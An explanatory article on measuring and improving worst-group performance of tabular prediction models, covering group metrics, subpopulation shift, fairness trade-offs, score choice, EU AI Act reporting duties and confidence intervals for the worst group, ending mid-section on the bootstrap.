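# Measuring and improving the worst-group performance of models on tabular data

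## Worst-group performance and what an average leaves out

Worst-group performance is how well a predictive model does on the group of people, or other cases, for which it is least accurate. Developers usually summarize a model's performance with a single average over everyone in a test, and a small group barely affects that average. A model can therefore score well overall while repeatedly making wrong predictions for a few hundred people.

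The problem arises with every kind of data, but it is easiest to study in tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns with one row per case, as in census, credit or patient records. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022), in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, note that tables are the most common format in medicine and finance. Tables also often include attributes that are useful for comparing people, such as race, sex or income. People often reported these attributes themselves, whereas in image datasets crowdworkers often guess them.

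### Predicting from a table

A prediction task on a table starts with rows whose outcomes are already known. In a credit table, each row might describe a past applicant. The columns, or features, hold information such as income, loan amount and credit history, and the outcome, or label, is whether the person later defaulted. A model predicts a row's label from its features. Developers usually split the rows into three sets. They fit the model on the training set, use the validation set to choose between candidate models and settings, and hold back the test set until the end, so that they measure final performance on rows they didn't use to build the model.

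A loss measures how bad a single prediction was. Most losses take confidence into account, so a model that gave a 95% chance of repayment to someone who then defaulted has a larger loss than a model that gave 55%. Accuracy is a cruder measure, the share of rows where the prediction matches the label. Developers mostly train on a smooth loss because it is easier to minimize, but report accuracy because readers understand it more easily. Standard training, also called empirical risk minimization (ERM), fits the model with the lowest average loss over all training rows. It weights every row equally and does not use group membership.

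Four families of model come up repeatedly in this field:

- Logistic regression adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability.
- A neural network passes the features through several layers of learned weights, and so can fit more complicated patterns.
- A tree ensemble, such as a random forest, XGBoost or CatBoost, combines many decision trees, each of them a sequence of simple questions about the features.
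- A tabular foundation model is a network pretrained on many tables, which predicts for a new table by reading its labeled rows as context.

TabPFN is a prominent example of the last kind. It is pretrained on large collections of synthetic tasks and handles a new dataset in a single pass, without further training (*Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN*, 2026).

Tree ensembles were the default choice for tables for decades, but foundation models have now overtaken them on standard benchmarks. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a technical report by the developer Prior Labs, ranks the company's newest models first among 89 methods on the TabArena benchmark. They beat the best competitor outside the foundation-model family on 96% of the data splits. Tuned conventional neural networks still performed best on very large tables and on tests with later dates or unseen groups. Rankings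 like these compare performance over whole test sets, so a top-ranked model can still perform poorly on one group.

### One figure for each group

A group is a subset of rows defined by a rule, for example all women over 60. Suppose that a table has n rows, that every row belongs to exactly one of K groups, and that group k has nₖ rows. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, write the loss of a model f on group k as the plain average over that group's rows:

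Lₖ(f) = (1/nₖ) · Σ ℓ(f(x), y), summing over the rows (x, y) of group k

Here ℓ is the loss on a single row. Two further definitions follow, both of which Gardner and colleagues use on tabular data:

worst-group loss = maxₖ Lₖ(f)

disparity = maxₖ Lₖ(f) − minₖ Lₖ(f)

With accuracy the direction flips, since higher is better. Worst-group accuracy is the smallest of the group accuracies, and disparity is the largest minus the smallest. The overall loss is made of the same parts, with each group weighted by its size:

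L(f) = Σₖ (nₖ/n) · Lₖ(f)

An invented example makes the effect of those weights plain. A lender tests a default-prediction model on 10,000 loan applicants in four groups.

| Group | Rows | Share of rows | Correct predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 60% | 5,400 | 90% |
| B | 2,500 | 25% | 2,200 | 88% |
| C | 1,200 | 12% | 1,020 | 85% |
| D | 300 | 3% | 210 | 70% |
| All | 10,000 | 100% | 8,830 | 88.3% |

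Overall accuracy is 88.3%, worst-group accuracy is 70%, and the disparity is 20 points. The mean group accuracy, which weights each group equally, is 83.25%.

Group D has little effect on overall accuracy. If the model got every applicant in D wrong, overall accuracy would still be 86.2%, and if it got every one right, 89.2%. The lender could also switch to a model that gains 1.5 points in group A and loses 30 points in group D. The 90 extra correct predictions in A would cancel the 90 extra mistakes in D, so overall accuracy would stay at 88.3% and standard training would not favor the first model over the second.

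For simplicity, the example defines groups only by an attribute of the applicant, while many studies use both the attribute and the true outcome, which gives a different table. It also treats 70% as exact, although 300 rows can only give an estimate.

Real credit data shows similar gaps. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) linked the credit reports of 50 million US consumers to property and demographic records. They then measured how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted later default among mortgage applicants. Rejected applicants have no mortgage to default on, so Blattner and Nelson looked at their other debts, such as car loans. The score's AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, was 7% to 9% lower for minority or low-income applicants.

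The worst-served group may not be the one an auditor expects. In *Beyond Aggregate Calibration*, Boddupalli (2026) trained XGBoost on 1,344,936 loans from the US platform LendingClub and split the borrowers into three income brackets. Calibration, the match between predicted and actual default rates, was nearly the same in all three. But the model identified 72.8% of defaulters in the low bracket, 66.7% in the middle and 56.0% in the high. By this measure, high-income borrowers were the worst served, which neither an overall figure nor a calibration check would have shown.

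Checking the groups on the training data is also not enough. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained an image model to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using 4,795 photographs in which most birds appeared against their usual background. Only 56 showed a waterbird on land. After standard training, the model classified every group perfectly on the training set. On new photographs, its accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% in the worst group.

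### When the mix of groups changes

An average also depends on who is in the test data. If the lender opens branches in a district where group D is common, its overall accuracy will fall even though the model and the applicants within each group are the same. This is called subpopulation shift, where the proportions of the groups change between training and use but each group itself does not. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) represents the training data as a mixture of K group distributions with shares pₖ, and the data in use as a mixture of the same distributions with new shares qₖ.

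The definition leaves out groups that never appear in the training data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of real-world shifts, treats that as a separate problem called domain generalization, as when a model is trained on data from a few hospitals and then used in another. The benchmark typically evaluates models by average error in that setting and by worst-group error under subpopulation shift.

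How much can a change of mix cost? Kim and colleagues prove a bound. Let Rₖ be the risk of group k, meaning the model's expected loss on a fresh row from that group, and let R(p) and R(q) be the average risks under the old and new shares. Then

|R(q) − R(p)| ≤ TV(p, q) · (maxₖ Rₖ − minₖ Rₖ)

where TV(p, q) = ½ · Σₖ |qₖ − pₖ| is the total variation distance between the two sets of shares. The half is there because every share that one group loses another group gains, and the sum would otherwise count it twice. TV is thus simply the fraction of the population that has to move to turn the old mix into the new one.

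The proof starts from the change in average risk, which equals Σₖ (qₖ − pₖ) · Rₖ. Some groups grew and others shrank, and the total growth and the total shrinkage both equal TV. So the change in risk is TV times the difference between the average risk of the groups that grew and that of the groups that shrank, with each group weighted by how much its share changed. Both averages lie between the lowest and the highest group risk, so they cannot differ by more than the range.

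In the lender's case the risks, taken as error rates, are 10%, 12%, 15% and 30%. Suppose that 10% of the population moves from A to D, which changes the shares to 50%, 25%, 12% and 13%. TV is 0.10 and the range is 20 points, so the bound allows a loss of up to 2 points. Overall accuracy falls by the full 2 points, from 88.3% to 86.3%, because everyone who moved went from the best-served group to the worst-served one. If the same 10% had moved from A to B, TV would be the same but accuracy would fall by only 0.2 points. Kim and colleagues account for this difference with an alignment factor between −1 and 1. Multiplying the right-hand side by this factor turns the bound into an equation. The factor is 1 for the move from A to D, 0.1 for the move from A to B, and negative when people move toward better-served groups.

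Disparity therefore matters even to a lender who cares only about the average, because it determines how far that average can move when the mix of customers changes. If every group had the same risk, a change in the mix would not affect the average.

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest expected accuracy a model can have on any mix of the groups. Sagawa and colleagues explain that the mixture with the highest average loss puts all its weight on a single group, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. So in the example, no mix of A, B, C and D can bring expected accuracy below 70%.

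Both results hold only if the model is fixed and the distribution within each group doesn't change. Neither applies if applicants in group D start to default for new reasons. Retraining matters too, because the mix of groups in the training data affects what a model learns about each one. Kim and colleagues simulated four groups that were equally common in the test data, and progressively increased the share of two of them in the training data. When those two made up 90% of the training rows, TabPFN's mean group accuracy was about 66% and its worst-group accuracy was about 31%.

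### Robustness and parity

Robustness researchers use worst-group performance to describe how a model holds up when the data changes, while group fairness researchers treat it as one of many possible criteria for fairness. Gardner and colleagues regard fairness and robustness as distinct concepts whose methods often share two goals, low disparity and good performance in the worst group. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Change is Hard* that when the groups depend only on an attribute such as sex or race, minimizing the worst-group loss is the same objective as what fairness researchers call minimax fairness.

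Most fairness measures, however, are parity measures, which compare groups with one another. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) lists the popular ones. Demographic parity requires the model to make positive predictions for the same share of each group. Equalized odds requires equal true positive and false positive rates across groups. Predictive parity requires positive predictions to be right equally often in every group. Worst-group performance instead measures how well the model does on the group it serves worst.

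Disparity between groups can shrink without any improvement in worst-group performance. If the lender replaced its model with one that is 70% accurate in all four groups, disparity in accuracy would drop from 20 points to zero, but group D would be no better off and the lender would make 1,830 more mistakes. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down and argue that many current fairness methods reach equality partly in this way. Diana and colleagues make the point more generally by comparing any model that has the same error g in every group with a model that minimizes the largest group error. The second model's largest error cannot exceed g, because otherwise the first model would have a smaller largest error. So no group does worse under the second model, and some may do better.

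That is a strong argument against equal error as a target, but the worst-group figure is still not sufficient by itself. If the lender raised group A to 99% and left D at 70%, worst-group accuracy would not change, but the gap would grow to 29 points. Someone who cares about relative standing will object to that change, and only a disparity measure shows it. Accuracy for a group in between, such as C, could also fall from 85% to 71% without changing the minimum. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) raises this problem for minimax models, which can have the same worst-group error but very different errors elsewhere, along with the question of why concern for the disadvantaged should stop at one group. This is a good reason to publish every group's result alongside the minimum.

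A performance gap between groups also does not by itself show that a model is at fault. Pfohl and colleagues show that even the best possible model will generally perform unequally across groups whose data differ. If groups default at different rates, a model that predicts as well as the data allow for each group will be calibrated in all of them but will usually identify different shares of their defaulters. Boddupalli's LendingClub results fit this pattern, so the recall gap alone does not show that a better model was available for high-income borrowers.

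Some researchers respond by aiming for a minimum level of performance instead of equality. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates that a system must reach for every group. The same debate is under way in medicine, where Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, found 63 fairness metrics across 42 studies. They report that some researchers expect performance to vary naturally between groups of patients and would rather secure a minimum acceptable level for all of them. When the rate is accuracy, this rule sets a minimum for worst-group accuracy. A minimum of 80% would rule out the lender's model because its accuracy for group D is too low, however high its average accuracy.

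## Choosing the groups and the score

Before measuring worst-group performance, an evaluator must choose which subsets of rows count as groups and which score to calculate for each. Either choice can change the verdict on a model, even if its predictions stay the same.

### Which attributes to check

Most studies start with attributes such as sex and race. Gardner and colleagues, for instance, used those two in five of their eight datasets. Starting with these attributes makes sense where discrimination is the concern, but it can miss the people for whom a model works worst.

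*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, audits forecasts for Alzheimer's disease. The models take a patient's measurements at one visit and predict biomarkers and cognitive scores 12, 24 and 48 months later, with a range for every measurement. Coverage is the share of later visits at which the true values fall inside the predicted ranges, and it should meet a set target, such as 90%.

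Conformal prediction is a standard way to set the width of such ranges. The developer holds back some patients whose later values are known, measures how far each forecast missed, and finds the distance that about 90% of the misses do not exceed. With 99 patients held back, that is the 90th smallest miss. Ranges that extend this far above and below each forecast will cover at least 90% of new patients from the same population, on average. But this guarantee holds only for the population as a whole, so the ranges can be too wide for patients who are easy to predict and too narrow for the others.

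Zhong and colleagues checked nine attributes in two cohorts, of 400 and 658 people. Some were demographic (sex, age, education, race) and others reflected clinical risk, such as diagnosis, symptom severity and the gene variant APOE4. For every attribute except sex, they named the highest-risk group before looking at any coverage figures. With two forecasting models and two coverage targets, this gave 68 combinations, and the high-risk group's coverage was below target in 57 of them.

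The paper's abstract attributes all 57 failures to ranges with a single width for the whole population, but its detailed results show those ranges failing in 44% of high-risk groups. The 57 therefore appear to include cases where only the second standard method, which sets a separate width for each group, failed. The comparison between kinds of attribute is clearer. With a single width for everyone, coverage fell short of the target by an average of 6.1 points in the clinical-risk groups and 0.0 points in the demographic groups.

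An auditor who looked only at the demographic average would therefore have found nothing wrong. The average of zero also hides failures in some demographic groups. Coverage was about 5 points too low for patients aged 80 or over and up to 9 points too low for patients with little education. Other groups offset this by exceeding the target. In one cohort, for example, one model covered 95.1% of visits by non-White patients against a target of 90%.

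Besides legally protected attributes, it helps to check attributes that make a case harder to predict, and those whose proportions are likely to change once the model is in use, such as region. These attributes need not describe a person. Kim and colleagues' benchmarks divide taxi rides by month, weekday and direction, and bank customers by the length of the last phone call. It also helps to fix the list in advance, as Zhong and colleagues did, because an evaluator who tries hundreds of groups and reports the worst will find some bad results by chance, especially in small groups.

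### Single attributes, intersections and coarse groups

An evaluator with several attributes can define groups by one attribute at a time or by combining attributes. Using sex and age separately gives overlapping groups, because an older woman is in both the group of women and the group of older people. Combining them gives disjoint groups, such as women over 60, and each person belongs to exactly one. Overall accuracy is the size-weighted average of the group accuracies only when the groups are disjoint, but an overlapping group's own accuracy is just as meaningful.

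Checking attributes one at a time can understate the problem, because a group's accuracy is an average over the smaller groups inside it and can never be lower than the accuracy of the worst of them. In the Alzheimer's audit, one model's prediction intervals had the same width for every patient and a coverage target of 90%. Coverage was 86% for APOE4 carriers and 75% for patients who scored above 4 on a scale of dementia severity, but only 64% for patients in both groups.

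The drawback of intersections is that they quickly become small as attributes are added. Three yes-or-no attributes produce six overlapping groups if taken one at a time or eight disjoint groups if combined, and ten produce 20 or 1,024. Gardner and colleagues used only two binary attributes per dataset, which gave four disjoint groups. When Kim and colleagues trained with known groups, they took attributes one at a time on five of their six datasets to avoid sparse intersections of three or four attributes. On the sixth, a US census dataset called ACS Income, they used all eight combinations of sex, race and outcome.

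Binary attributes are coarse, too. If race has only two values, White and non-White, poor performance for one minority can disappear into the average for all of them. How bad a group can look also depends on its size. Suppose that a model has an overall error rate of e, and that a group makes up a share π of the rows. Even if every one of the model's mistakes fell in that group, its error rate could not exceed

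e / π

In the lender's example, 11.7% of all predictions are wrong. A group with 60% of the applicants can therefore have an error rate of at most 19.5%, but in a group with 3% of them, every prediction could be wrong. Zhong and colleagues give the equivalent bound for coverage. If the ranges miss a share α of the whole population, the coverage of a group that makes up a share π of the population can fall short of the target by at most α(1 − π)/π. With α at 10%, a group containing 80% of the patients cannot be more than 2.5 points below target. A good result for a very broad group is therefore partly due to the group's size, and is only weak evidence of how well the model works for the people in it.

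### When nobody recorded the attribute

Sometimes the table lacks the attribute the evaluator wants to check. Lenders, for example, often do not know an applicant's race. The most reliable remedy is to collect it, if only for a random sample of the test set, or to link the rows to another source that records it, as Blattner and Nelson did when they linked credit reports to demographic records.

Another option is a proxy, which is a guess at the attribute based on other data, such as a person's name and address. Proxies tend to make the groups look more alike than they are. Suppose that 80% of the applicants whom a proxy places in group D belong there and the other 20% belong to group A. If the proxy's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, measured accuracy in D will be 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 90% = 74%, so the lender will overestimate the model's accuracy for the group, which is really 70%. If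 the two kinds of mistake are related, measured accuracy can be too high or too low. They would be related if, say, the model were unusually accurate for the members of D whom the proxy misclassifies.

Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues note in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* that earlier work had proposed proxies only for parity measures. They study two more flexible standards. Multiaccuracy requires predictions to be right on average in each of many overlapping groups, and multicalibration requires them to be well calibrated in each.

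### Groups that include the outcome

The groups so far have been attribute groups, which are defined by an attribute such as sex or age. A person belongs to the same group whether or not they later default. Many studies instead use attribute-by-label groups, which combine the attribute with the true outcome, so women who defaulted form one group and women who repaid form another. Yang and colleagues also describe defining groups by the label alone, which amounts to the problem of class imbalance, where one outcome is much rarer than the other.

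Attribute-by-label groups became common because they reveal failures that grouping by attribute alone can hide. In Sagawa and colleagues' bird photographs, the model had learned to rely on the background, and there were only 56 waterbirds on land, compared with 3,498 landbirds on land. If all photographs taken on land were grouped together without separating them by bird type, a model could misclassify all 56 waterbirds and still be 98.4% accurate in that group.

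Including the outcome also changes what worst-group accuracy means. Call default the positive outcome. Recall is the share of actual defaulters that the model identifies, and specificity is the share of people who repaid that it correctly predicts would repay. If a share b of an attribute group defaults, then

accuracy = b × recall + (1 − b) × specificity

The share b is the group's base rate. Splitting the group by outcome separates the two terms, because accuracy among the group's defaulters is its recall and accuracy among those who repaid is its specificity. Worst-group accuracy over attribute-by-label groups is therefore the lowest recall or specificity across all values of the attribute.

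Group D in the lender's example has 300 applicants, of whom 60 defaulted and 240 repaid. The model is right about 18 of those who defaulted and 192 of those who repaid, so its accuracy is 70% and its specificity is 80%, but its recall is only 30%.

How low the recall is depends partly on the decision threshold, which is the estimated risk above which the model predicts default. Standard practice is to set it at 50%. Where defaults are rare, few applicants ever reach an estimated risk of 50%, so the model misses most of the people who do default. Suppose the lender lowers the threshold for group D:

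| Group D | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters identified, of 60 | 18 (30%) | 36 (60%) |
| Repayers identified, of 240 | 192 (80%) | 168 (70%) |
| Accuracy in D | 70% | 68% |
| Plain average of the two rates | 55% | 65% |

With attribute groups, the change lowers the worst-served group's accuracy from 70% to 68%. With attribute-by-label groups, the worst result in D doubles from 30% to 60%. The model's risk estimates are the same in both columns. Anyone comparing a new training method with an old one should therefore check whether simply changing the threshold would have produced the same gain.

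Lowering the threshold further would raise recall and reduce specificity, so the minimum of the two is highest roughly where they are equal, though that point isn't necessarily best for the lender or the applicants. The lower threshold finds 18 more defaulters but wrongly flags 24 more people who would have repaid, and people in group D who would have repaid may well see the change as a loss. The lower threshold is worth using only if missing a defaulter is more than 24/18, or about 1.33, times as harmful as flagging a good applicant.

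The two definitions also favor different models. If the lender predicted that nobody in D would default, accuracy in the group would rise from 70% to 80%, an improvement by the attribute-group measure. By the attribute-by-label measure, the result would be 0%, because the lender would no longer identify any defaulters in D.

They also protect against different changes. With attribute groups, the 70% floor for any mix of A to D no longer holds if a recession raises the default rate. If half of D's applicants defaulted, and recall and specificity stayed the same, accuracy in D would fall from 70% to 55%. A minimum over attribute-by-label groups allows for this because it also covers mixes with more defaulters.

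Splitting groups by label as well as attribute makes the test very demanding. Where outcomes are hard to predict and one of them is rare, even the best possible model will miss most of the rare cases at a 50% threshold. A low score for the group may then reflect the base rate and the threshold more than any neglect of the group. Attribute groups are better for checking whether a community receives accurate decisions overall. Attribute-by-label groups are better when false positives and false negatives hurt different people, or when a model may be using the attribute as a shortcut to the outcome.

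### What each score hides

Many scores other than accuracy also depend on base rates. For example, a model could use no information about individuals and assign everyone in a group that group's default rate as their risk. The table shows this model's scores in three groups, with a decision threshold of 50%.

| Score | 5% default | 20% default | 40% default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 80% | 60% |
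| Log loss (lower is better) | 0.199 | 0.500 | 0.673 |
| Squared error (lower is better) | 0.048 | 0.160 | 0.240 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Calibration gap | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recall | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The model is equally unable to tell who will default in all three groups. Accuracy, log loss and squared error still look best for the group with the fewest defaults, so differences between groups on these scores can simply reflect their different default rates.

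Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Squared error, also known as the Brier score, is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. If a borrower defaults after the model predicted a 95% chance of repayment, the log loss is 3.00 and the squared error is 0.90. If the model had predicted 55%, they would be 0.80 and 0.30. Under accuracy, either prediction counts as one mistake. Log loss has no upper limit, so one confident mistake can dominate the result for a small group.

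A partial remedy is to compare each group's loss with the ignorant model's loss in the same group. Suppose the log loss is 0.450 in the group with 20% defaults and 0.190 in the group with 5%. The second loss is much lower, but it is only about 5% below the ignorant model's loss for that group, while the first is 10% below.

AUC avoids this problem because it compares defaulters with non-defaulters within the group, however many there are of each. But it depends only on the order of the risk estimates. If the model halved every estimate in group D, the group's AUC would not change, although the lender would badly underestimate the risk. Within-group AUC is also unaffected if the model ranks the whole of D too high or too low relative to everyone else.

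Calibration has the opposite weakness. The ignorant model is perfectly calibrated, since 20% of applicants default in a group where it predicts 20%, but it doesn't distinguish between applicants within the group. Boddupalli's LendingClub audit found a milder version of this, with nearly equal calibration across income brackets but very different recall. Recall doesn't count false alarms, so a model that flagged everyone would score 100%.

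Precision, the share of flagged people who default, makes up for that omission, but it depends heavily on the base rate. At the lower threshold in group D, the model flags 108 people and 36 of them default, so precision is 33%. In a group with a 5% default rate, the same recall and specificity would give a precision of under 10%. Yang and colleagues argue that worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision have a fundamental trade-off, and that researchers should stop relying on worst-group accuracy alone. Their benchmark also reports precision, calibration error and several other measures.

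When the outcome is a number, such as income, squared error will usually be larger for a group whose incomes vary widely than for a group whose incomes are similar. A few very large errors can also outweigh all the others.

The choice of score matters more for some scores than for others. Gardner and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.87 between overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy across the datasets and algorithms they tested, so choosing a model by one usually gave a good result on the other. But they used attribute groups. With attribute-by-label groups, overall and worst-group accuracy can move in opposite directions, as they do when the threshold changes in group D. Gardner and colleagues also measured CVaR, the average loss over the fraction of rows with the highest loss, and found that some models with a good CVaR had very low accuracy.

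It seems best to choose the score based on how people will use the predictions. A lender that sets interest rates from the estimated risk needs good calibration in every group. If the lender only approves or rejects applicants, recall and specificity at its approval threshold matter more.

### Closing a gap by serving everyone worse

Disparity alone is a poor target, whatever the score. Levelling down, which means making results worse for the better-served groups, can reduce disparity without helping the worst-served group, and can even leave that group worse off. Suppose the lender replaced its model with a coin toss for each applicant. Accuracy, recall and specificity would all be about 50% in every group, and disparity would fall from 20 points to roughly zero, so a developer who chose between the two systems on disparity would choose the coin toss. But correct predictions would fall from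 210 to about 150 in group D, and from 5,400 to about 3,000 in group A.

Less extreme versions of this occur in real comparisons. On a dataset of taxi rides in Mexico City, Kim and colleagues compared CatBoost with GEORGE, a training method that infers groups by clustering the data and then focuses training on the worst of them. CatBoost had a mean group accuracy of 76.0% and a worst-group accuracy of 58.7%. GEORGE narrowed the gap between the two from 17 points to 11, but it was less accurate on both measures, with a mean of 64.0% and a worst-group accuracy of 52.8%. On three of the other four datasets, however, GEORGE's worst-group accuracy was more than 17 points higher than CatBoost's.

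### A minimum averaged over attributes

"Worst-group accuracy" does not always mean the accuracy of a single group. An influential variant comes from *Latent Score-Based Reweighting for Robust Classification on Imbalanced Tabular Data* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which proposed a method for giving more weight to underrepresented rows in training. Kim and colleagues adopted its benchmark and state the scoring rule explicitly.

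The rule takes one binary attribute at a time. Pairing the attribute with a binary outcome gives four groups, for example men and women who did and did not default. The evaluator calculates accuracy in each of the four and keeps the lowest. After doing this for every attribute, the evaluator averages the results. If 𝒜 is the set of attributes, and acc(a, g) is the accuracy in group g for attribute a, then

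reported worst = (1/|𝒜|) · Σₐ min₉ acc(a, g)

reported mean = (1/|𝒜|) · Σₐ ¼ · Σ₉ acc(a, g)

where g runs over the four groups of each attribute.

The reported worst figure is an average of the lowest accuracies for each attribute, so it can be higher than the true minimum. If the lowest accuracies for sex, age and region were 30%, 55% and 65%, the reported figure would be 50%. The rule also never combines attributes, so it would not detect a failure confined to older women who defaulted. Kim and colleagues average again to summarize five datasets in one number, which draws on 16 separate minimums and can be high despite a serious failure in one group of one dataset.

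The reported mean is also easy to misread, because it is the average of the groups' accuracies, not ordinary accuracy. In one dataset, about 85% of online shopping sessions end without a purchase, so a model that always predicted "no purchase" would have an ordinary accuracy of about 85%. Its reported mean would be exactly 50%, because it would be right on every session in the two groups without a purchase and wrong on every session in the two groups with one. Its reported worst-group accuracy would be 0%. A method can also raise the reported mean while making more mistakes overall. In group D, the lower threshold raised the average of recall and specificity by 10 points but reduced accuracy by 2 points.

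Averaged over the five datasets, CatBoost had a reported mean accuracy of 72.8% and a reported worst-group accuracy of 46.0%. A coin toss would score about 50% on both measures, so it would beat CatBoost on worst-group accuracy even though CatBoost is the more informative model. CatBoost's low score largely reflects how rarely it predicts the less common outcome at the usual threshold. Results under this rule are comparable with one another, but not with worst-group accuracies for attribute groups like those of Gardner and colleagues.

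### What EU law asks for

The European Union's AI Act will make some of this reporting compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess a person's creditworthiness. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for possible biases and take measures against them. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state, where appropriate, how the system performs for the specific people or groups on whom it is meant to be used. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to give the accuracy for such groups as well as the expected overall accuracy.

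The Act does not specify the groups, the score or a minimum score. A lender could therefore report accuracy for men and women but omit recall, or leave out intersections of groups. Technical standards may narrow that freedom. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems has appeared, and it deals with quality management.

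The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties, partly because the standards were delayed. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The amendment also helps with unrecorded attributes. Its new Article 4a, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, allows providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of personal data, including ethnicity and health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and appropriate safeguards are in place.

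## Estimating the worst group's error from a finite test set

The lender's figure of 70% for group D comes from 300 applicants, and a different 300 from the same group would have given a slightly different figure. The lender needs the model's true accuracy for the group, meaning its accuracy on the whole population from which those 300 are a random sample. The uncertainty is easy to calculate for one group chosen in advance. But when an evaluator reports the lowest accuracy among many groups, that figure tends to be too low, because it is usually partly due to bad luck.

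### An interval for one group

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The simplest method treats the measured accuracy as normally distributed around the true one. If a group has n test rows and a measured accuracy of p, the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. In group D the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 300), or 2.6 points, so the interval is 70% plus or minus about 5 points.

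This approximation is inaccurate for small groups and for accuracies close to 100%. If a model is right about all 10 people in a group, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids this by using exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit is the true accuracy at which the model would have a 2.5% chance of getting at least the observed number of predictions right, and its upper limit is the true accuracy at which it would have a 2.5% chance of getting at most that number right. For 10 out of 10, the interval runs from 69% to 100%. For 210 out of 300, it runs from 64.5% to 75.1%, almost the same as the normal approximation.

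Clopper-Pearson intervals capture the true value at least 95% of the time at any group size, and usually more often, so they are a little wider than necessary. The Wilson interval is narrower and also works reasonably well in small groups. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a toolbox for comparing a model's performance across groups of patients, uses it for accuracy, recall and specificity. The plain normal interval can also come close to the intended 95%. In simulations in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), intervals of this type captured the true value 91.4% of the time in groups of 10 and 95.6% in groups of 200.

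The n in these formulas is the number of rows the score uses, which can be much smaller than the number of rows in the group. Group D's recall of 30% comes from only 60 defaulters, so its Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 19% to 43%. The formulas also assume rows are independent. Five hospital visits by one patient carry less information than five visits by different patients, so treating one patient's visits as independent makes the interval too narrow.

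### Why the lowest estimate is too low

Suppose that a model's true accuracy is 85% in each of 20 separate groups, and that the test set has 100 rows from each. The standard error in each group is 3.6 points, so by chance the lowest of the 20 scores will be about 78% on average, and the highest about 91%. The evaluator would report a worst-group accuracy 7 points too low and a disparity of 13 points, when the true disparity is zero.

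The next table gives the average lowest score for other numbers of groups, with a true accuracy of 85% in all of them.

| Number of groups | 100 test rows each | 1,000 test rows each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 84% |
| 20 | 78% | 83% |
| 100 | 75% | 82% |

An audit with finer groups tends to report a lower worst-group accuracy, even if the model's true accuracy is the same for every group. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), a benchmark of image datasets, makes the same point and warns that worst-group accuracy becomes unreliable when there are many small groups.

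The bias also depends on how close the groups' accuracies are. The lender's group D is 15 points below the next-worst group, so sampling error is very unlikely to change which group comes last, and the estimate of 70% has almost no bias. The bias is largest when all groups are nearly equal. This distorts comparisons of training methods, because the estimated worst-group accuracy will be too low for a method that brings every group to the same accuracy, but about right for a method that leaves one group far behind.

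Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that the usual measures of disparity have the same problem. They divided 5,000 simulated people into 5 to 150 groups and compared the measured disparity with the true one. On average, the measured values were too high for the gap between the highest and lowest group, their ratio, the largest distance from the mean, the average distance from the mean and the variance. A model's performance could therefore appear to vary more by language than by age because there are more languages than age bands.

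For the variance, they derived the exact size of the bias. If σₖ is the standard error in group k, then

expected measured variance = true variance + average of σₖ² over the groups

To correct the measured variance, Lum and colleagues estimate each σₖ², subtract the average of these estimates, and replace any negative result with zero. In the example with 20 groups, the true variance is zero and each σₖ² is 0.85 × 0.15 / 100, or 0.001275. The measured variance will also be about 0.001275 on average, so the correction removes all of it. Lum and colleagues do not offer an equivalent formula for the minimum, so an evaluator who wants the worst group's accuracy needs another method.

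### The bootstrap and its weakness

The bootstrap is a common way to get a confidence interval for a score when there is no convenient formula for the interval. The evaluator randomly draws as many rows as the test set contains, with replacement, and recalculates the score on them. They repeat both steps perhaps 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. This works well for a score such as the AUC of one reasonably large group.

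Resampling works badly for a minimum because it adds a second round of noise to the measured accuracies. In the example, these already range from about 78% to 91%. Each group's resampled accuracy varies around its measured value, and the lowest in each resample averages about 75%. The upper end of the resulting 95% interval would typically be around 80%, below the true worst-group accuracy of 85%.

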